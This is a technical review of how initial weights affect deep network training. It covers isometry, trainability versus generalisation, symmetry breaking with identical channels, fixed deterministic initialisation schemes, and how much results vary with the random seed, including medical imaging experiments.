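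Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ the targets and $U_t$ the network's outputs after $t$ steps. Write $B_i$ for the product of all the weight matrices before layer $i$ and $A_i$ for the product of all those after it. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the outputs by approximately

$$U_{t+1}-U_t\approx-\eta\,\alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_iA_i^T\,(U_t-Y)\,(B_iX)^TB_iX.$$

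Each term is the contribution of one layer. It depends on the signal that reaches the layer, $B_iX$, and on the path from there to the output, $A_i$. With orthogonal weights of the correct scale, all $L$ terms are initially identical, and for $d$ outputs the sum becomes

$$-\eta\,\frac Ld\,(U_t-Y)\,X^TX.$$

Ordinary linear regression would take the same step with a learning rate $L/d$ times as large. The network's learning rate therefore has to shrink as $1/L$, but depth doesn't make learning slower than regression in any direction.

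As the weights change, they stop being orthogonal. Hu and colleagues show that the deviation stays small if the hidden layers are wide enough. The error shrinks geometrically, so the total distance that any weight matrix moves is finite, and it is at most $c/L$ for some $c$ that does not depend on depth. An orthogonal matrix of width $m$, in their scaling, has singular values of $\sqrt m$. Over $L$ layers, the relative change in any product of consecutive matrices is then at most

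$$\left(1+\frac{c}{L\sqrt m}\right)^L-1\le e^{c/\sqrt m}-1.$$

This is below 10% once $\sqrt m$ exceeds about $10.5\,c$, whatever the depth. Near-isometric products keep the error shrinking, and the shrinking error limits how far the weights can move, which in turn keeps the products near-isometric. Only the product of all the layers has to change substantially, because it must come to match the target. The necessary width depends on the data, the target and the number of outputs. The error falls as fast as in linear regression, up to a constant, at the best learning rate the theorem allows.

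In a deep, narrow network with Gaussian weights, a typical signal shrinks with depth. If the width grows more slowly than $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$, both the output and the gradients start out exponentially small. The error then begins near $\tfrac12\|Y\|_F^2$, the value for a network that outputs zero. Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the error stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times $\|Y\|_F^2$ for a number of steps that grows exponentially with $L^\gamma$. Du and Hu had already shown that Gaussian weights work if the width grows in proportion to depth, which is therefore close to the slowest growth that works.

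To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with 1 to 700 layers and widths of 10 to 1,000 on 16 synthetic examples with 1,024 inputs and ten outputs. The width needed for training to succeed rose linearly with depth under Gaussian initialisation but stayed almost constant under orthogonal initialisation. The theorem requires layers at least as wide as the input, and these networks were all narrower, so the advantage of orthogonal initialisation extends beyond the conditions of the proof.

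The 4,000-layer MNIST experiment fits the same pattern, since its layers had only 128 channels. However, the theorem doesn't cover convolutions or the hyperbolic tangent, and its guarantee concerns only training speed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the benefit has the same source in nonlinear networks, because near-isometric networks are nearly linear.

### Fitting the training images without recognising new ones

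A network that fits its training images quickly may still fail on every new image. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derived separate conditions for the two abilities in networks of unlimited width. The neural tangent kernel then stays fixed during training, and the expected outputs on the training images after time $t$ are

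$$\left(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\right)Y,$$

where $\Theta$ is the matrix of kernel values between training images. The largest eigenvalue of $\Theta$ limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long the slowest component takes to learn. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, therefore measures how hard the network is to train.

After training, the expected outputs on new images are $\Theta_{\text{new}}\Theta^{-1}Y$, where $\Theta_{\text{new}}$ holds the kernel values between new and training images. If a new image has the same kernel value with every training image, this expression carries no information about its class. If the labels are also shifted to mean zero, the prediction is zero.

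The condition number and the predictions change with depth as follows, for $m$ training images and either a fully connected network or a convolutional one that feeds every position directly to the classifier.

| | Ordered phase, $\chi_1<1$ | Critical, $\chi_1=1$ | Chaotic phase, $\chi_1>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | grows exponentially | approaches $(m+2)/2$ | approaches 1 |
| Predictions on new images | keep their size | shrink as 1/depth | shrink exponentially |

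In the chaotic phase, a deep network maps different images to unrelated representations. It can easily fit the training images by memorising each one separately, but it generalises poorly because the representation of a new image resembles none of theirs. Exploding gradients do not prevent the fit in this limit if the learning rate falls exponentially with depth. In the ordered phase, the network maps all images to similar representations, so training takes exponentially long, although a network shallow enough to train can also generalise.

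The critical value follows from a short calculation. Each layer multiplies the old kernel value by the local slope of the similarity map and adds the covariance of the activations, which approaches $q^*$ for every pair of images. The slope is one for an image paired with itself, so that entry grows to $q^*l$ after $l$ layers. For two different images, the gap in similarity closes as $1/l$ and the slope is about $1-2/l$. The kernel value $p_l$ therefore obeys

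$$p_{l+1}\approx\left(1-\frac2l\right)p_l+q^*,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p_l\approx\frac{q^*l}3.$$

For $m$ images, a matrix with $q^*l$ on the diagonal and a third of that elsewhere has one eigenvalue of $(m+2)q^*l/3$, and the rest are $2q^*l/3$. At any large depth, their ratio is therefore $(m+2)/2$, or 501 for 1,000 images. For ReLU, the slope is about $1-3/l$, and the same steps give a ratio of $(m+3)/3$.

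Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz tested the theory on convolutional networks with 400 combinations of weight variance and depth, using 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted the training images perfectly but scored about 10% on test images, no better than guessing. The theory also explains the test accuracy of critical networks with thousands of layers, because a $1/l$ decline is slow.

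The theory also offers an explanation for why deep networks with spread-out kernels generalise little better than fully connected ones. After enough blurring, their kernels become almost identical to those of fully connected networks. The explanation is less complete for the networks it was meant to cover, because they averaged over positions before the classifier, and in the theory averaging over $n$ positions raises the critical condition number to $(nm+2)/2$.

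Isometry does not affect these results, because the kernel depends only on averages that are the same for Gaussian and orthogonal weights at infinite width. Isometry can make a deep, narrow network trainable, but how well that network generalises depends on how its layers change the similarities between images.

### Isometric networks on ImageNet

For their experiments with the shifted ReLU on ImageNet, a harder test than MNIST or CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues removed the skip connections and batch normalisation from standard residual networks and called the result ISONet. It combines three near-isometric parts: the delta kernel at initialisation, the shifted ReLU, and a penalty during training. The penalty measures how far each kernel, convolved with itself, is from the delta kernel.

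The next table separates the contributions of the three parts in 34-layer networks. The ordinary start is He's initialisation.

| Activation function | Initial kernels | Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Ordinary | No | 63.09% |
| Shifted ReLU | Ordinary | No | 67.35% |
| Shifted ReLU | Ordinary | Yes | 68.50% |
| Shifted ReLU | Delta | No | 68.55% |
| Shifted ReLU | Delta | Yes | 70.45% |

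The activation function makes the largest difference, adding 4.3 points on its own. An isometric start then adds 1.2 points without the penalty and 2.0 points with it. The penalty's benefit differs by less than a point between the two starts, and the isometric start and penalty together add 3.1 points. Qi and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so the differences of one or two points are less certain than the effect of the activation function. The strength of the penalty needs little tuning. Accuracy stayed between 70.08% and 70.45% over a tenfold range and fell to 69.32% when the penalty was three times as strong as the best setting.

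Isometry matters more as depth increases. The accuracies below are percentages, and "failed" means that a network did not converge or stayed below 40%.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 65.67 | 63.09 | failed | failed |
| Plain with batch normalisation | 68.98 | 69.43 | 70.00 | failed |
| ISONet | 67.94 | 70.45 | 70.73 | 70.38 |
| Residual, Fixup | 68.63 | 71.28 | 72.40 | 73.18 |
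| R-ISONet with dropout | 69.17 | 73.43 | 76.18 | 77.08 |
| Standard residual with dropout | 68.91 | 73.35 | 76.40 | 77.99 |

At 101 layers, ISONet was the only network without skip connections that trained. But it gained almost nothing beyond 34 layers, while the standard residual network improved by more than four points. The 10,000-layer experiments had shown the same pattern on easier data, where isometry made deeper networks trainable but did not make the extra layers useful.

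R-ISONet restores the skip connections and, much like SkipInit, adds multipliers that start at zero. Without batch normalisation the network tends to overfit, so adding dropout before the classifier raised its accuracy at 50 layers from 74.20% to 76.18%. R-ISONet's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the standard residual network's at every depth, and higher than Fixup's.

These results do not show how much the near-isometric kernels contribute to R-ISONet. The comparison network that failed at 34 layers and beyond had skip connections but no normalisation or multipliers, and multipliers alone had been enough in De and Smith's networks. An R-ISONet with ordinary kernels and an ordinary ReLU would have separated the effect of the kernels from that of the multipliers.

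Qi and colleagues also used R-ISONet to find objects in COCO, a collection of about 120,000 annotated photographs. The images are so large that each processor handled only two at a time, too few for reliable batch statistics. R-ISONet has a practical advantage here because it works without batch normalisation. The 34-layer R-ISONet scored 36.2 for locating objects with boxes and 33.0 for tracing their outlines, against 35.0 and 32.2 for the standard residual network. At 50 layers, R-ISONet scored 37.3 and 34.4, against 37.0 and 33.9.

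### Where the choice of initial weights stops mattering

In an ordinary residual network with batch normalisation, orthogonal initial weights bring no measurable benefit. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports training such networks on CIFAR-100 from three kinds of initial weights, with five runs for each.

| Initial weights | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
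|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 77.40% | 0.33 |
| Glorot and Bengio | 77.43% | 0.37 |
| He | 77.78% | 0.16 |

He's scheme did slightly better, and did so again when Oh and colleagues modified the skip connections so that each branch added only the component of its output perpendicular to its input. A poorly conditioned kernel does less harm in a network with batch normalisation and skip connections than in a plain one.

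Oh and colleagues may have used PyTorch's usual orthogonal initialiser, which flattens the kernel into a matrix and so does not make the convolution an isometry. If so, their comparison tested the orthogonal weights that most practitioners use rather than properly orthogonal kernels.

Orthogonal weights help most in plain networks with many more layers than channels, where they can determine whether training makes progress at all. The benefit is about one or two points in Qi and colleagues' 34-layer networks, which have a suitable activation function but no normalisation. It is even smaller in shallow networks, and Day and colleagues found almost no benefit at the depths that gave their fully connected networks the best accuracy.

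### Isometry after training begins

Hu and colleagues' guarantee that layers stay near-isometric during training covers only wide linear networks. In other networks, training may destroy this near-isometry. Qi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason the 10,000-layer networks were much less accurate than the best classifiers. The small grid is a more direct explanation for much of the gap, since the 50-layer network at full image size started from the same kind of critical initialisation and was eight points more accurate.

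Work on predictive coding, a training method inspired by the brain, raises the same suspicion. In predictive coding, the network adjusts its neuron activities step by step until they settle, then updates each weight using only information from neighbouring neurons (Innocenti, 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*).

*μPC* (2025) introduces a way of scaling the layers that lets predictive coding train networks with more than 100 layers. The paper also tests orthogonal initial weights, because they too keep the forward signal stable with some activation functions, but they worked less well than the new scaling. The paper suggests this is probably because the weights lost their orthogonality during training. It proposes a penalty to preserve orthogonality, which would add another setting to tune.

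The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In the paper's experiments, the activities became much harder to settle during training in all but the linear networks. But this difficulty grew in a similar way under other kinds of initial weights, so it does not show that a loss of orthogonality was the cause. The ReLU networks also had a disadvantage from the start, because orthogonal weights do not give them a stable forward signal.

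Continual learning provides a more direct test. A network learns a long series of tasks, starting each one with the final weights from the previous task. Many networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes keeping the weights near-isometric throughout, so that every task has a good starting point. All the networks in its main experiments started with orthogonal weights, and the methods differed in what they did afterwards.

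The argument uses the same condition number of the neural tangent kernel as the theory of trainability. The next task could depend on any direction, so none should be much slower to learn than the others. Near-isometric layers help because they preserve the geometry of the inputs in the kernel.

To keep a weight matrix $W$ near-isometric, the method adds the penalty

$$\|W^TW-I\|_F^2=\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2,$$

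where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. (If $W$ has fewer rows than columns, $WW^T$ takes the place of $W^TW$.) Adam, a common training algorithm, divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its typical size, which would distort the penalty differently for every weight. The paper's version, AdamO, therefore applies Adam to the task's gradient alone and subtracts the gradient of the penalty in a separate step. This took a few per cent more time and 4–5% more memory in the experiments.

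The penalty can also revive ReLU neurons that output zero for every example. Such neurons receive no gradient from the task, so ordinary training cannot change their incoming weights. The penalty pushes the rows of $W$ to stay perpendicular to one another, so when the weights of active neurons move, those of inactive neurons move too. This can make some inactive neurons respond to inputs again. In measurements, the method reduced or reversed the build-up of inactive neurons.

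Some of the networks used MaxMin instead of ReLU, which takes neurons in pairs $(a, b)$ and puts the larger value first. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so with orthogonal weights the Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input. MaxMin leaves $a+b$ unchanged and turns $a-b$ into $|a-b|$. This is the absolute value again, applied to half of the directions after a rotation, so it too can send different inputs to the same point. Networks of this type can still approximate any function that never increases distances.

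The supervised experiments used three kinds of task series, with eight random seeds per method.

| Task series | Network | Number of tasks | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with their pixels in a new order | Fully connected | 1,000 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 images with random labels | Fully connected | 200 | 256 |
| CIFAR-100 images with reshuffled labels | Convolutional | 1,000 | 40 |

The near-isometric methods did better than the alternatives in all three, although the margin was narrow with reshuffled labels, where most methods did well. In another experiment, networks learned to play four simplified Atari games over 20 cycles. Networks trained with the standard algorithm gradually lost their ability to learn, while those trained with AdamO kept it.

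One alternative regularly resets the sum of the squared singular values of each weight matrix to its initial value, and another controls only the largest singular value. Both did worse than controlling all the singular values, much as critical Gaussian weights did worse than orthogonal ones at 4,000 layers. But this comparison used shallow networks, with four hidden layers in the fully connected case and three convolutional layers in the other, so the benefit has little to do with carrying signals through many layers.

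The convolutional networks are also only approximately isometric, because the penalty acts on the flattened kernel. A preliminary test on a four-block transformer was consistent with the convolutional results. AdamO remained stable at a learning rate at which the versions without it deteriorated, even though every version had skip connections.

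## Replacing random weights with fixed ones, and the effect of the seed

Almost all the networks described so far started from random weights. In a wide layer, the particular draw has little effect on norms and similarities, but a network may still need some randomness because random weights also make the channels of a layer different from one another. If all the channels initially computed the same thing, training might never separate them.

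Blumenfeld and colleagues tested this with ConstNet, a residual network in which all the channels of a layer are identical before training.

### A network with identical channels

ConstNet follows the layout of Wide-ResNet, a residual network with up to 640 channels per layer. Its first convolution averages the three colour channels and copies the result to every output channel. Each residual block applies a ReLU and one convolution, then adds the result to its input. The convolution's weights all start at zero, so the block starts as the identity. Where the number of channels grows, a $1\times1$ convolution averages the incoming channels. The final classifier also starts at zero.

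The gradient for the weight that links input channel $j$ to output channel $i$ at kernel position $s$ is

$$\sum_p\delta_i(p)\,x_j(p+s),$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of channel $j$ and $\delta_i$ is the gradient that arrives at channel $i$. If all the $x_j$ are equal and all the $\delta_i$ are equal, the sum is the same for every pair of channels. Every pair then receives the same update, and the channels are still identical after the training step. A layer with 100 input and 100 output channels has 90,000 weights in its $3\times3$ kernels, but they only ever take nine different values. The whole network can do no more than one with a single channel per layer.

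Symmetry breaking, the process by which identical channels become different, needs an outside disturbance that affects them unequally. Dropout is one such disturbance because it switches off some activations and not others. The table shows ConstNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 300 epochs.

| Initial weights | Disturbance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random (He) | Not needed | 95.40% |
| Identical channels | Rounding errors and 1% dropout | 95.46% |
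| Identical channels | Rounding errors | 95.37% |
| Identical channels | None | 24.79% |

Rounding errors in the graphics processor (GPU) were enough for a network with identical channels to match the accuracy of a randomly initialised one, but without them it did little better than guessing. In *ZerO Initialization*, Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021) found the same contrast in an 18-layer version, which reached 94.6% accuracy with rounding noise and 27.6% without it.

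The residual blocks start as exact identities with or without rounding noise, so their Jacobians are perfectly isometric even in the failed runs. Isometry preserves signals as they pass through the layers, but it cannot make identical channels differ.

Blumenfeld and colleagues calculated that ConstNet's initial neural tangent kernel is that of a linear classifier, which cannot come close to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training must therefore have created nearly all the network's useful features.

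### Why rounding errors are enough

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the usual 32-bit format, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0 because $10^8+1$ is rounded to $10^8$, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that a GPU splits a long sum into parts, and that the order in which it combines the partial results affects the total. With the standard settings, this order can vary, so two identical channels can receive slightly different gradients.

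Such differences start at about one part in ten million, but training enlarges them. Two channels that differ slightly receive slightly different weights in the next layer and therefore different gradients at the following step. If each step enlarged the difference by 1%, it would grow ten-million-fold in about 1,600 steps, or roughly four passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size in these experiments. The actual growth rate varies, but the training curves of ConstNet with identical channels did typically run a few passes behind those with random weights.

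But relying on rounding errors is risky. In further experiments with only 200 passes, the result depended on the GPU and the number format.

| GPU and number format | Rounding noise | Rounding noise and 0.1% dropout | 0.1% dropout only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080, 32-bit | 94.09% | 94.83% | 92.72% | 24.96% |
| RTX 2080, 32-bit | 77.81% | 94.78% | 92.69% | 24.80% |
| RTX 2080, 16-bit | 38.61% | 94.58% | 91.99% | 22.55% |

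The 77.81% is an average over very unequal runs. On that GPU, more than half of the runs ended below 80% because the channels separated too late or not at all. The 16-bit format did even worse, possibly because 16-bit numbers near one are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can erase small differences before they grow.

Dropout alone left a gap of about two points because Blumenfeld and colleagues did not apply it to the first convolution, whose channels therefore stayed identical. Applying it to every layer closed the gap. Even with rounding noise, ConstNet with identical channels failed at high learning rates at which the randomly initialised version still trained.

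### Small differences have to travel too

A disturbance in one layer helps the other layers only if it reaches them. Blumenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with LeakyNet, which has no skip connections. Its activation function $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU with slope $r=0.01$ for negative inputs, and it satisfies

$$\sigma\!\left(-\tfrac1r\,\sigma(x)\right)=-x.$$

The first $\sigma$ leaves a positive $x$ unchanged. Multiplying by $-1/r$ then gives $-x/r$, which the second $\sigma$ scales to $-x$. The first $\sigma$ scales a negative $x$ to $rx$, and the same multiplication gives $-x$, which is positive and passes through the second $\sigma$ unchanged. Suitable multipliers between the layers therefore make each pair of layers linear, and the signal keeps its size at any depth.

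The weights at the centre of each kernel can be either an identity matrix, which passes each channel on separately, or an averaging matrix, which sets every output channel to the mean of all input channels. If the incoming channels are identical, both give the same output, so the usual analysis of signals and gradients does not distinguish them. If the channels differ slightly, the identity preserves the differences and averaging removes them. Averaging also makes the gradients that pass back through the layer equal across channels. Differences can get through an averaging layer only after training has made its weights unequal.

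Blumenfeld and colleagues trained LeakyNet on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of averaging layers, using four runs for each. The last column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between filters in the same layer after training, for the layer where it is highest.

| Identity layers | Averaging layers | Accuracy | Highest filter similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 94.05% | 0.27 |
| 12 | 1 | 94.34% | 0.25 |
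| 10 | 3 | 93.47% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 5 | 87.85% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 7 | 44.89% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 13 | 29.77% | 1.00 |

With averaging throughout, the accuracy was close to that of ConstNet without rounding noise. Networks that instead used a weighted mixture of the averaging and identity matrices in each layer all trained equally well if the mixture contained some of the identity, so a partial path for the differences between channels was enough.

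Random weights gave 95.57%, one and a half percentage points more than the best-connected identical channels in the first row, so a network can recover from a symmetric start, but not always completely.

### Fixed weights that differ between channels

Channels can differ from one another under a fixed initialisation. Identity matrices, as in Qi and colleagues' delta kernels, leave the extra channels empty wherever a layer widens.

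Zhao and colleagues proved that initialising with a padded identity can limit a ReLU network throughout training. If $n_x$ inputs enter a wider hidden layer this way, the extra neurons receive no gradient and never become active. Training then changes each hidden weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most $n_x$, however wide the network is. A three-layer network trained on MNIST, which has 784 inputs, stayed at this limit even when its hidden layers were much wider.

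Their scheme, ZerO, fills the widening layers with Hadamard matrices, which contain only $1$ and $-1$ and have perpendicular rows. Each is built from the one before:

$$H_0=1,\qquad H_m=\begin{pmatrix}H_{m-1}&H_{m-1}\\H_{m-1}&-H_{m-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

With three inputs and four neurons, ZerO uses the first three columns of $H_2$. If the inputs are $0$, $a$ and $b$, the neurons receive $a+b$, $b-a$, $a-b$ and $-a-b$, apart from a scale factor. When $a$ and $b$ are each $1$ or $-1$, exactly one of these is positive, and it is a different one for each of the four combinations. After ReLU, the signals therefore span all four dimensions, although the layer has only three inputs.

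In convolutions, ZerO places its matrices at the kernel's centre and initialises the last convolution of each residual block to zero. Layers that keep the number of channels the same get identity matrices, and layers that reduce it get truncated identity matrices.

ZerO still duplicates some features, though. When a layer doubles its channels from 64 to 128, it uses the left half of $H_7$, which is two copies of $H_6$ stacked vertically, so every feature appears twice. Later widening layers give the two copies different outgoing weights, which lets training separate them. After the last widening, only the classifier can separate them, and its initial matrix has nonzero weights for only as many channels as there are classes. In a ten-class network with 512 final channels, most of the pairs would stay identical without rounding noise or dropout.

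*IDInit* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fills a widening layer by repeating the identity matrix. With $n$ input channels, the weight $W_{ij}$ is one if $i$ and $j$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, and zero otherwise. This duplicates features, so the method adds random noise of about one millionth to the weights equal to one, and is therefore not completely deterministic. It also changes two other parts of the network.

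- The last layer of each residual branch starts with pairs of weights of plus and minus one millionth instead of exact zeros. Its output is still almost zero, but more of its weights receive a gradient.
- They reshape a padded identity into the kernel, so that channels can copy from different positions in the patch rather than only from its centre.

A 20-layer residual network initialised with plain identity matrices reached 87.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 92.90% with only the tiny weights, 90.43% with only the reshaped kernels, and 93.22% with both.

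Identity matrices can also make whole layers alike. Pan and colleagues cite a result by Bartlett and colleagues that if every layer of a linear network starts as the identity and every training step uses the full data set, the layers stay equal and cannot learn a target that reverses the sign of some direction. Each layer multiplies that direction by a factor that starts at one, and the factor would have to pass through zero, where its gradient vanishes. Small batches avoid the problem by giving the layers different updates. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next step, strengthens this effect.

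Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, use waves instead. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs,

$$W_{ij}=a\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi ij}{n}+\frac{2\pi i}{m}\right),$$

where $a$ sets the variance to Glorot and Bengio's value. Row $i$ is a wave with $i$ cycles. The positive and negative weights of a row cancel, apart from a few rows in layers with more outputs than inputs. In random networks, inputs with a positive mean push a neuron up or down according to the sum of its weights, so many neurons are on or off for nearly all inputs. With He's initialisation, 51% of the neurons in the last layer of a small test network were positive for more than 80% or fewer than 20% of inputs, compared with 0.2% under the sinusoidal scheme.

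Weights that add up to zero also stopped the collapse of angles in Nachum and colleagues' random networks. A random matrix has this property too if one subtracts the mean from every row. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues did not train such a network, so their results do not separate the benefit of balanced weights from that of removing randomness. Near-isometry is an unlikely explanation for the benefit. In a square matrix, their formula makes row $n-i$ the exact negative of row $i$ and sets rows $n/2$ and $n$ to zero. A $64\times64$ matrix therefore has rank 31 and deletes more than half of all directions. (The problem does not arise when a matrix has more than twice as many columns as rows.)

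Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, builds filters from cosine waves of increasing frequency. In most layers, these filters are nearly perpendicular to each other. The next table compares all four schemes with the usual random weights in residual networks.

| Scheme | Depth and data set | Fixed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
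| ZerO | 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.87% | 94.85% |
| ZerO | 50 layers, ImageNet | 76.57% | 76.54% |
| IDInit | 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 93.36% |
| IDInit | 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.04% | 94.06% |
| IDInit | 50 layers, ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.70% |
| Sinusoidal | 50 layers, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 67.5% |
| Cosine | 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 78.3% |

Most of the differences are negligible. The cosine comparison is the most precise, with 20 runs per side and a statistical test that rules out a gap of more than half a point. The sinusoidal scheme's lead of 3.5 points comes from runs with a constant learning rate. With two other training algorithms it led by 8.4 and 14.6 points, but the randomly initialised networks reached only 53.1% and 37.3%. Ordinary residual networks reach 77 or 78% on the same data with standard training, so these experiments mainly show that the scheme helps when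 the training procedure is poor. On MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, random orthogonal weights did better with two of the three training algorithms.

Fixed weights can speed up training even when the final accuracy is the same. The 56-layer IDInit network needed 26 passes to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 34 for He's scheme. But fixed schemes can also do poorly when they don't suit the network. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ZerO reached only 90.57% at 56 layers, well below random weights. They attribute this to shortcuts that pad new channels with zeros, which leave many weights without a gradient.

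Two measurements suggest different answers to whether trained weights still depend on the initial ones. In ConstNet, the similarity between filters converged to nearly the same value in almost every layer, whether the channels had started identical or random. But Zhao and colleagues found that kernels trained from ZerO usually had a lower effective rank than those trained from random weights, and they could remove 25% more of the weights without losing accuracy. Different initialisations can therefore lead to equal accuracy and still leave lasting differences in the weights.

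### What changes when the seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In most training programs, it determines the initial weights, the order of the images and their random crops and flips. A difference in results between two seeds could come from any of these.

Published results do not always make clear whether the seed changed the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that its three seeds changed the initial weights but not the data order, because the training software shuffled the data with a separate generator. The reported spread is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the data order had also varied.

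Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, varied the three sources separately in image classifiers. After four passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when all three varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After a single pass, varying all three gave a standard deviation of 1.33 points, and varying any one alone produced 60–75% of the total variance.

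Three shares of at least 60% add up to at least 180%, whereas the total would be 100% if the sources acted separately. Training seems to amplify any early difference until two runs are almost as far apart as if every source had been changed. Jordan also disturbed networks during training and found that the earlier the disturbance, the more their predictions differed from those of an undisturbed copy. The same kind of amplification makes ConstNet's channels differ, starting from rounding errors. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a very different final model.

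Fixing the initial weights should therefore reduce the spread in accuracy only moderately as long as the order of the data still varies. ZerO's results fit this. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.13 and 0.07 for He's scheme. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

Sources of randomness also overlap in image generators. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Across seeds, the score had a standard deviation of 0.438. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.294, only the order of the data 0.221, and only the noise added during training 0.336. The spread did not shrink as training went on. But 24 runs with identical seeds, which differed only in rounding errors, had a standard deviation of 0.047, less than the error in measuring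 the score. Rounding errors can change the weights of such a model without much effect on its average quality.

The order of the data can matter more than the initial weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained a network on a small synthetic task from the same initial weights with four different data orders. The network generalised with two of the orders. It only memorised the training examples with random reshuffling, and it did not learn at all with an adversarial order. One of the successful orders later failed with one of six seeds. The paper suggests that the initial weights may be the cause, but each seed also selected different training examples.

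Accuracy can be nearly the same across training runs even when the runs differ on many individual images. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 test images are ambiguous, and each run classifies each of them correctly with probability one half, independently of the others. The accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, but for any two runs, one will typically be right and the other wrong on about 500 images. Someone who cares only about average accuracy can ignore the seed, but it matters to anyone who relies on the prediction for one of the ambiguous images.

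### Rare heart rhythms and a fixed start

Shkolnikov looked for such hidden differences in networks that recognise twelve heart rhythms from electrocardiograms. The main network, a Conformer, combines convolutions with attention layers, which relate distant parts of the recording. Shkolnikov measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen recording with a given rhythm higher than one without it.

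Over 20 seeds with random initial weights, the average AUC across the twelve rhythms ran from 0.926 to 0.967, a range of about four percentage points. Individual rhythms varied much more. The table compares these runs with 20 that started from fixed orthogonal weights, which combined cosine waves with Hadamard and similar matrices. Each range is the difference between the best and worst runs, in percentage points.

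| Rhythm | Test recordings with it | Range, random weights | Range, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus arrhythmia | 77 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Supraventricular arrhythmia | 14 | 20.2 | 11.5 |
| Trigeminy | 2 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The most striking figure, a 31-point swing in the AUC for trigeminy, rests on two positive recordings. With two positives, the AUC is the average of two numbers, each the share of the other recordings that score lower, so one positive recording moving past 62% of the rest is enough to produce the swing. Shkolnikov argues that tests on other parts of the data confirm that this class is unstable. Those tests are at least as much evidence that the AUC depends on the choice of test recordings, because it still had a standard deviation of 17 points across three test sets when the weights and data order were fixed. The figures for sinus arrhythmia are more reliable, but there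 the spread narrows by less than two points.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The random networks differed in their initial weights, whereas the fixed ones could differ only in the order of the data. The fixed networks also counted rare rhythms more heavily during training. A fairer test would reuse one random draw in every run. Shkolnikov did this with five data orders, and the standard deviation of the average score was 0.002, compared with 0.003 for the combined fixed scheme and 0.012 for cosine weights alone. Reusing the same weights removes the variation between draws, whether those weights are orthogonal or random.

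In a larger comparison with 20 runs per scheme, results with cosine weights had a standard deviation of 0.010, the same as with random weights. The other fixed schemes had standard deviations between 0.005 and 0.008, but the differences were not statistically significant. Fixed weights may make failure less likely. When random networks also emphasised rare rhythms more, 2 of 20 runs collapsed, while none of the 80 runs with fixed weights did.

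Chest X-rays provide better evidence about individual classes, since most of the 14 conditions have many more test cases and neither group gave extra weight to rare classes. Cosine weights narrowed the range for 11 of the 14 conditions, and the mean range fell from 7.9 to 5.6 points. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with 1,089 test cases, the range fell from 13.0 to 3.5 points. However, all 14 ranges come from the same 20 runs per scheme, so one unusually bad run with random weights could have widened many of them. The standard deviation of the average scores was larger with fixed weights in five of seven medical image collections, equal in one and smaller only for the chest X-rays.

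Shkolnikov also removed the remaining sources of variation. A formula based on the golden ratio determined the order of the recordings, and the GPU added numbers in a fixed order. Two runs on the same hardware then produced the same trained weights, bit for bit. Another laboratory with the same equipment can therefore reproduce the network exactly, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of order. The mean AUC over three test sets fell from 0.955 with ordinary shuffling to 0.941 with the fixed order, and its standard deviation rose from 0.012 to 0.031. Other seed-free orders, each tried once from the same initial weights, gave AUCs from 0.479 to 0.947. The worst of them grouped similar recordings together, so successive batches contained too little variety.
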